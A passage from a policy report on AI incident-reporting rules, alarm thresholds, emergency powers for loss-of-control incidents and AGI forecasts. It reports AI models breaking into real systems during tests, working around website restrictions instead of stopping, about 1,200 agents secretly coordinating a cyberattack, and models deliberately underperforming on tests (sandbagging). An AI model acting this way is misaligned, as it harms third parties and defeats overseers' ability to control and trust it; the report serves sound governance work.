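7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessors escalate an incident at once if it meets the third criterion, even if nobody has been hurt. They also escalate severe harm that spreads across borders. For a near miss, or a less severe incident with effects abroad, they issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. They discard everything else. These outcomes concern international action, so a national regulator could still have good reason to act on a discarded incident.

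| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images without consent, some of them of minors | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
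| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
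| A Russian network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The Grok incident shows how the sequence works. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 images an hour. AI clearly caused the harm, no exclusion applied, and nothing on the list for immediate escalation had happened. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, which is too low to escalate. But the images had the same root cause, so the assessors could judge them together under the fourth criterion. Gomez and colleagues put the combined severity at 4 or 5, and since the harm crossed borders, the incident escalated.

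That result is open to doubt. The same paper reports that when the team applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining scores across categories. An official who followed the criteria strictly could have stopped at an alert.

The coding agent is the closest of the ten to the loss-of-control scenarios that worry AGI planners, but it led only to an alert. Nobody had identified the model or its operator, so it would have been hard to tell whether anyone had lost control of it. The school shooting failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the violence, although the developer may have had a warning that the police lacked. A regulator that first checks whether AI caused the harm needs another way to receive information like this.

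Gomez and colleagues both designed the criteria and chose the incidents, and they acknowledge that other assessors might classify some incidents differently. The exercise is a good way to find gaps in the rules, but ten incidents cannot show how often real alarms would fail.

### Why alarms fail

Gomez and colleagues identify four faults in current rules and find a better model in finance for three of them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology failures.

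Most AI rules take effect only after someone has been harmed. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But the developer may detect the theft and never learn what the thieves did next. Gomez and colleagues recommend requiring reports before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. Their precedent is the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. The list of events that require such early reports has to be short, or regulators will receive too many to notice the important ones.

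The rules also treat each incident separately. SB 53 refers to harm from a single incident and has no provision for adding up smaller ones, whereas DORA requires firms to combine failures that have the same root cause. Grouping is harder for AI because the incidents may involve several developers, none of which can see the others' records. Even shared records would not always be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, which AI companies' data would not have revealed.

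A third fault is that companies cannot easily test whether they have crossed some of the thresholds. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. An engineer could monitor for such breaches only after someone had listed all the relevant duties and decided what a breach of each would look like in the data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but so high that a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both.

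DORA's thresholds are in between. They include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a disruption of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000. A bank can take most of these figures from its own systems, but a developer whose model anyone can download has no count of its users. A regulator could therefore copy DORA's approach only for services that developers run themselves. Gomez and colleagues also present no evidence on how many incidents DORA misses.

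Finally, some harms continue indefinitely, with no event to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) proposed treating a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Usually nobody can tell whether a particular distressed user would have come to harm without the malfunction. If the regulator counted the whole group as an incident, it would be on constant alert.

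Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance, as banks do for losses from fraud, and raising the alarm when the rate changes abnormally. For example, a regulator might accept 0.07 per cent as the baseline and require a report at 0.09 per cent. With the same number of users, that would mean a report once about 640,000 people showed these signs. But this accepts the first 500,000 as normal. A regulator can use a tolerance to detect deterioration, but still has to decide separately whether the baseline is acceptable.

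Developers would also need to measure the same things. OpenAI counted signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic looked for conversations that could seriously undermine users' control over their own beliefs or actions. Anthropic found such conversations in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the two companies measured different things, a regulator cannot combine their figures or use them to compare the companies.

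### Incidents as broken safety claims

Another way to avoid waiting for harm is to count any event that weakens a developer's safety claims as an incident. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a national security case before they release a frontier model. This is a type of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an event that weakens a claim in the case.

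Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. If such a user did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it, even if the user had attacked only a practice system. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that incident systems in aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research also cover near misses or early warning signs.

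The proposal deals well with the first of the four faults and partly with the third, because a specific claim is easier to test than a phrase like "serious harm". It does much less for cumulative or continuing harm, since Ortega restricts it to extreme threats to national security. Because the developer writes the claims, a company that promised very little would also have little to report. An official would therefore have to approve the case before release.

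The word "weakens" also needs a threshold. People find new ways around models' safeguards all the time, and nearly every one weakens some claim slightly. A regulator could require immediate notice only when a claim no longer holds, and a monthly summary of evidence that merely weakens one. It could then see when many small failures were undermining the same claim.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

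In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

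In a much less dramatic incident that July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

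The table shows how each rule would probably apply to these incidents. The last two rows are proposals.

| Rule | Break-ins during tests | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply | No report, for the same reason |
| EU code of practice | Report within five days if the breach was serious | Probably no report |
| SB 53 | Probably no report without death, injury or deception of the developer | No report |
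| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Probably no report, for the same reasons | No report |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Escalate if the developer had lost control, otherwise probably alert | Alert at most, unless part of a more serious pattern |
| Ortega's proposal | Report within 24 hours if the safety case covered testing | Report within 24 hours if it weakened a claim |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a report of the break-ins, because its five-day limit explicitly covers cyberattacks and its duties last for a model's entire life. But it covers only "serious" incidents, and it uses the AI Act's definition, which is based on harm, so a developer could argue that a break-in that did little damage did not qualify. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, which left it with only the vaguer duty in Article 55. And if the victims were outside the EU, the developer might dispute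 whether it had to report at all.

In Philadelphia, the police had the tip but no reason to think that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had records of what the model had done but took weeks to recognise the problem. No regulator had the tip or the records. The code asks developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, but such a search is unlikely to have found a tip that the police had treated as spam.

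A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much. Under all these rules and Ortega's proposal, the deadline is counted only from when someone knows or has good reason to suspect an incident has occurred. If a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident, replacing a 15-day deadline with a 24-hour one reduces the total delay from 75 days to 61. Regulators could gain far more by setting a deadline for detection. They might require developers to review the records of every AI agent with internet access within a week, and to keep those records long enough to investigate.

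The false tip to the police would also have looked more important alongside the other cases, because a series of agents working around restrictions on real websites suggests a common weakness. DORA would require a bank to assess related failures like these together. No AI rule in the table required Anthropic to do so, although it eventually published the cases as a group.

The British government had better information about the unsanctioned actions in its own tests because its AI Security Institute ran those tests and did not have to wait for a developer to notice or report anything. A smaller country could get some of the same information through an agreement with the institute, which would probably be quicker than setting up its own testing body.

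### Can regulators rely on model tests?

Tests can warn a regulator before any incident occurs, but they can stop registering progress as models improve. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, often reach saturation within two years of release. The best models then answer nearly every question correctly, and further improvement no longer changes their scores. An indicator based on such a test therefore can't alert officials to further gains when they most need the warning.

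Contamination makes scores too high. If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model may have memorized them without being able to solve similar problems. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented this in many widely used tests. They recommend secret and regularly updated questions, as well as tests that generate new questions as the model takes them. Keeping questions secret is difficult because they pass through the developer's computers whenever the evaluator tests a model there. The evaluator needs either its own copy of the model or an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep the questions.

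Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) showed that several models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. The experiment was artificial and cannot show how often models do this in ordinary safety tests. The EU code includes this behaviour in its definition of deception. The reverse happened in the break-ins of 2026, when models went too far after discounting the evidence that they were outside a test. In both situations, evaluators cannot assume that a model would behave the same way outside a test as it does in one.

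These faults could make an otherwise useful trigger worthless. In the earlier example, an alarm meant a 1.6 per cent chance of disaster, enough to justify a precaution with a 1 per cent threshold. If half of the dangerous models hid their abilities, the indicator would go off in only 40 per cent of the years before a disaster, instead of 80 per cent, and the chance after an alarm would be

(0.002 × 0.4) ÷ (0.002 × 0.4 + 0.998 × 0.1) ≈ 0.8 per cent

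The precaution would no longer be worth taking, and 60 per cent of disasters would happen without an alarm. Contamination that doubled the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent would also reduce the figure to about 0.8 per cent, though the indicator would still detect as many disasters as before.

A regulator can partly protect itself by trusting high scores on tests of dangerous abilities more than low ones. If a model demonstrates a dangerous ability on new questions, that is strong evidence that it has it. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, particularly if the developer ran the test and the model could tell it was being tested. Before an official lowers the escalation level because of a low score, an outside evaluator should repeat the test with fresh questions and check records of the model's ordinary use.

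## What could a regulator do once the alarm is raised?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate through a message board, although their developer had meant to keep them apart. Over several days they exchanged 70,000 messages and files without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them carried out a cyberattack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that OpenAI was testing the agents and that their target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

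A regulator that learned of such an attack while it was still going on would have little published advice to follow. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing these incidents, finds that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides RAND's advice into detection, escalation and containment. The official on duty would have six steps to take: confirming the incident, settling who leads, getting information from the developer, containing the system, telling the public and allies, and standing down.

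### Confirming the incident

Officials have to establish that an AI system is involved and that its operator has lost control of it. Somani and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. In crisis exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants without clear triggers spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The early signs may also be undramatic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about the institute's research, suggests that operators would probably lose control gradually.

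Officials will have to act before they have a full explanation. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system has gone wrong. A duty director could ask two narrower questions. Is the agent taking unauthorised actions on somebody else's system, and can its operator stop it? The director might be able to answer the first within hours from the victim's logs, and the second by phoning the operator.

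At this stage, a regulator needs the right to see those logs. A financial or energy regulator can usually demand them from the firms it licenses. Hugging Face is not a bank or a power company, so officials in most countries would probably have had to rely on it to share them voluntarily.

### Settling who leads

A government can usually name a lead body without passing a law, but it has to do so before the crisis. Australia's crisis framework puts the cybersecurity minister in charge of cyber incidents, which it defines as events affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. But Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by two staff members of the charity Good Ancestors, points out that a model can copy itself and evade its operator without affecting any of these. Officials would then have to argue during the crisis about who should lead the response.

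The British government is planning its response to serious harm by AI agents, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament of 12 October (Narayan, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the digital ministry are involved, but the statement does not say which would lead. A reasonable default is for the cyber centre to lead on the first day and the institute to act as technical adviser, since the centre already handles major attacks. Ministers could change the arrangement once they knew more. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, wants AI institutes to have a formal role in crises, because they have research links and agreements with developers that other public bodies lack.

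### Getting information from the developer

The developer knows things that nobody else can find out quickly, such as which model is running, how many copies there are, what passwords they hold and whether the company can still cut them off. A regulator can prepare questions about these in advance, but it also needs the power to demand answers within hours, which regulators in most countries don't have.

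Without that power, officials depend on cooperation. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) reports that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government already faces hurdles, and expects it to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from transparency. A company in a crisis has lawyers, investors and possibly prosecutors to think about, so it is likely to be least willing to cooperate then. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers, which would give the regulator a second source inside the company.

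If the developer is abroad, the regulator may still have power over a local subsidiary, a cloud provider or the banks that use the model. For anything beyond that, it has to ask the developer's home government, which goes much faster if the two have already agreed on a contact.

### Containing the system

If the agent still depends on the developer's servers, the developer can revoke its access. If it has copied itself elsewhere, the data centre hosting the copy can disconnect the machines. Organisations under attack can also take their own systems offline. Somani and colleagues consider ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects it.

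Developers, data centres and victims can all act voluntarily. To compel a developer or a data centre, a government generally needs emergency legislation or a specific statutory power. Sector regulators can more easily tell licensed firms to protect themselves, so defensive disconnection is the most realistic measure for many countries. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. They did not need power over any AI company, but their users lost the services.

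Planning ahead can reduce the disruption from containing an AI system. In-Q-Tel recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, setting out what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause of a problem. In a hospital, the plan might list the tasks that staff would take over by hand. A health regulator could ask for such plans now, and they would be just as useful after an ordinary software fault.

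### Telling the public and allies

A regulator can usually warn the public under its existing powers, although confidentiality rules may prevent it from naming a company. The warning should tell people what to do, such as install an update or prepare for a payment service outage. The lead body should issue it, because contradictory statements from several agencies would make the next warning less credible.

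Deciding what to share with other countries is harder. Participants in RAND's European exercises discussed whether to share threat intelligence only with small groups of trusted allies or broadly, even with potential adversaries. Broad sharing helps every potential victim, but it may also reveal to attackers which weakness the agent used. Officials could share the signs of an attack and the fixes widely, and share the attack method only with allies.

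The law may limit in advance whom a regulator can warn. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would restrict international information-sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulators elsewhere, such as in Japan or Brazil, should find out before an emergency whether British authorities could lawfully warn them.

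### Standing down

Nobody can prove that every copy of an escaped model is gone, so officials need a practical standard for ending the emergency. For example, they could end it once engineers have shut down all known copies, victims have changed their stolen passwords, and two weeks have passed without new activity.

A regulator that can order a shutdown should also have authority over the restart. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the British bill, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, that would require data centres to take mitigation measures and introduce incident monitoring before resuming operations. That rule seems sound, but someone has to inspect the work promptly, or a three-day shutdown could last a month. Chatham House also recommends auditing afterwards what worked and what did not, preferably by an international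 body.

### Britain's missing powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI emergency. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* lists the powers the think tank wants: to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's report, told TIME that ministers might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The report contains 34 proposals, including regular exercises with officials. Shaffer Shane presents them as a substitute for regulating models directly, because he assumes dangerous models will be more widely available than anyone would like.

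The think tank was probably too absolute. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations on almost any subject if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, and these could well cover cutting off a domestic data centre. But nobody has tested the act against an AI company, and ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new statute. Officials would therefore have to work out the legal basis for an order just when they needed to give it. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on an upcoming review of the act, which would be a good opportunity to settle the question.

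In September 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an explicit last-resort power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That objection holds for a model running in California, but a domestic shutdown power would cover an agent running in a data centre in Slough.

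Three days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent their release. The Information Commissioner's Office, however, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

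A government spokesperson responded to the committee's complaint about powers by calling Britain's security institute the best-resourced in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and October's budget plans included another £120 million for it, but it has no powers. A second parliamentary committee has since called for a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

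In October, the government proposed a new clause on AI in the cyber bill. According to Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, the clause would let the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. He considers it too narrow because companies would still not have to report near misses. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

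Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and have their models tested, with sanctions for refusal and little time for Parliament to scrutinise it. She also fears that companies will keep new models out of Britain, citing research that found 7 per cent of releases delayed or withheld there compared with the United States. Both critics have a point, since a clause can be vague about which companies it covers and still miss the early warnings. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would mainly help officials investigate, and they would need a separate power to contain a runaway system.

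### The United States, the EU, Australia and China

The United States has most of the leading AI developers but no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The government has recognised this gap in its national AI Action Plan, which says that the government should build AI into existing incident-response doctrine for the public and private sectors (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

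The United States' main recent step is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

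These deadlines mostly concern prevention, but the auditors could also help in an emergency. An auditor who already knows a company's systems might confirm an incident in hours, if the contract allows the auditor to talk to the government. This arrangement is weak because a company can change its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing development.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the five. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3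 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are meant for enforcing product law, however, and the articles set no timetable for an emergency. The Commission has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation. Withdrawing a model from the market also does not stop copies already running on other people's servers. A national regulator in the EU should therefore plan to use the AI Office for information and its own country's cyber and emergency laws for containment.

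Australia has already faced this question. It emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked a government health statistics website, The Straits Times reported. The incident fitted the existing framework quite well, because breaking into a website is clearly a cyber incident. The gaps that Open Forum identifies would matter more if a model spread without breaking into anything. One of those gaps is in the law on critical infrastructure, which does not treat the computing behind frontier AI as a distinct source of risk. Officials might therefore have no established relationship with the data centre operator whose help they needed.

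China may be ahead in its written plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines define severity levels and a four-phase response, according to Open Forum. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the country's existing emergency system is a good foundation. Since the early 2000s, China has used one framework, called "One Plan, Three Systems", for all kinds of disasters, so AI can be added to a structure that local officials already know. But including a hazard in a plan is a small part of being ready for it, as Britain's influenza plan showed.

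### Experts take months to hire

Every step above requires people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for AI companies, universities or research organisations. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI examines how quickly the US government could bring them in during a crisis. Even its faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and each has a further drawback:

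- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but not from for-profit companies, which rules out the frontier developers.
- Expert and consultant appointments can reach people in private firms. The appointees may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so a specialist may have to accept a large pay cut.

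Security clearance adds to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take more than a year. Many AI experts in America cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens. Experts who work for AI companies often own shares in them, which creates a conflict of interest, and few would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of experts the government has already vetted and cleared. They would train together and have job protection like that of military reservists. A cheaper option is to pay contractors a retainer so they are available from the first hour. Both avoid the cost of permanently employing hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries.

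A reserve might still be short of people in an emergency. If a model escaped from a leading developer, the company would need its safety engineers as much as the government did, and the institute expects employers to resist lending staff. It would also be unwise to have a company's own employees judge whether it had lost control of the model. Reservists should therefore come from many employers, including universities. A small regulator doesn't need a corps, but it could arrange clearance now for three or four academics and pay them to join its exercises.

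### Building the network beforehand

The government also needs working relationships with developers, cloud providers and foreign officials. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues concluded that officials had to build such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic. Chatham House instead found that governments in the same three crises more often used existing mechanisms than invented new ones.

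The two accounts can be reconciled, because officials expanded these networks under pressure from something that already existed. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, was set up in April 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, but it grew out of a forum that the G7 countries had created ten years earlier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had opened only months before the WannaCry attack. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the international network of AI safety institutes, and Chatham House suggests that allied members form joint rapid-response teams.

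Governments can also draft agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. American officials had a complete text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A regulator could do the same on a smaller scale by drafting a data-sharing agreement or an order to a data centre.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a more formal arrangement called a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For example, a cloud provider might plan to delete a compromised account at once,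 while the police were counting on the provider to preserve the evidence.

Part of the argument rests on experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to prevent a disaster. When they don't know where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. A registry would tell each organisation what the others intended to do, but the danger point would remain uncertain. Companies may also file plans they don't intend to follow. Mengesha suggests making them post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Nobody has tried this for AI, and developers would surely resist it. A regulator could begin with a voluntary version covering the five or six companies it would have to call first.

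### Could emergency powers be misused?

Emergency powers can also do harm quickly. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency had happened. Many US states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but these laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor could cite a vague AI threat to justify any of these actions.

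The recent past gives the argument some force. During the pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both limits came after governors had used the powers. The Cato Institute wants legislatures to set limits for AI beforehand:

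- Trigger: a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own unexamined warning would not be enough.
- Approval: a declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Duration and scope: declarations would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

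The approval and duration limits would rarely block a justified response, because nearly all the urgent work in a case like the Hugging Face attack would fall within the first 14 days. British law already has limits of this kind. Ministers can make emergency regulations immediately, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The law that gives a regulator emergency powers should also cover what happens if the legislature cannot meet, for example because an attack has disrupted transport or communications.

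The trigger is more of a problem, because an independent finding may take too long. The Cato Institute says that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours, but METR usually needs at least a week or two for an evaluation. Suppose an escaped agent doubled the number of machines it controlled every 12 hours. It would control 64 times as many after three days and more than 16,000 times as many after a week. This rate is invented, but at any similar rate, a governor who waited a week for a finding would have little chance of containing the agent.

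A warning from inside the company that no one has independently checked may also be the only evidence available, as in the British government's Take-Off scenario, where the leading system hides its goals. A better rule would let the regulator issue an order lasting perhaps 72 hours on credible evidence from any source, and require an independent finding to extend it. The finding would need to cover only what the system was doing and whether anyone could stop it, because establishing the cause might take weeks.

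How far a regulator's powers extend depends on how the law is drafted. Disconnecting servers is much milder than seizing a building, but a data centre's lawyers might well describe it as commandeering property. If legislators want officials to be able to disconnect servers, the law should say so explicitly and set out compensation for customers who were not involved in the incident.

Courts provide another check. Under Sobel's amendment, the government would give a data centre as much notice of a shutdown as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. Delaying the shutdown until the hearing might give an agent days to copy itself elsewhere, whereas an operator that had to comply first and could go to court the next morning would lose perhaps a day's business if the order was mistaken. Chatham House also wants judicial limits and strict transparency for emergency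 powers, but it would have the powers activate automatically under predefined conditions. Automatic activation goes too far for a power to shut down a data centre that hospitals may also be using.

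## Is it too early to plan for AGI?

Standby powers, exercises and vetted experts all cost money, and AGI does not exist yet. Critics who would rather wait reason roughly as follows:

- AGI has no agreed definition and may never arrive as a single event, so governments have nothing definite to prepare for.
- Nobody can forecast when it will come.
- Plans written this early will therefore turn out wrong.
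- Wrong plans do damage, because they restrict useful technology and are hard to undo.

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat AI as another general-purpose technology and reject the picture of a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. They object to special measures against that hypothetical system. Their argument does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell points out.

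### Would AGI arrive as an event?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the usual sceptical complaint, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, misses the point, because people ought to notice when somebody builds something as momentous as AGI is supposed to be. In their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a company's claim to have built AGI is "not an actionable event" for policymakers or anyone else. Their main economic reason, also given in their earlier paper *AI as Normal Technology*, is that new technology takes decades to spread. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before AI changes much.

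Labour statistics have so far supported *AGI is not a milestone*. In May 2026, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and some jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation were still growing. But its argument about safety is less persuasive. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first.

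Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make an important exception for attackers, who they accept do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute policy essay, May 2026). The danger then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The slow adoption of electricity in factories therefore offers little reassurance to a financial supervisor worried about hacking.

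Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a catastrophic loss of control rests on adoption. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself on less important decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail. But in the break-ins of 2026, models reached other people's computers during tests, before anybody had decided to trust them with anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was limited and that developers can fix their testing arrangements, but a check at the point of adoption still doesn't prevent accidents that happen before it.

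Regulators can plan for AGI even though it is a poor milestone. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that outperforms people in 80 per cent of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20 per cent. Regulators can avoid this problem by basing their triggers for action on particular abilities, such as hacking.

### Forecasts of AGI and their record

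Published forecasts for AGI and similar milestones range from 2027 into the next century. Sarma and colleagues report forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and two surveys of AI researchers. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records on short-term questions) in April and May 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government.

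Two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported Hassabis's latest forecast in October, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported Legg's in November.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
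| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AI passes the website's own, less demanding test | About 2033 |
| Experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
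| National security practitioners | April–July 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
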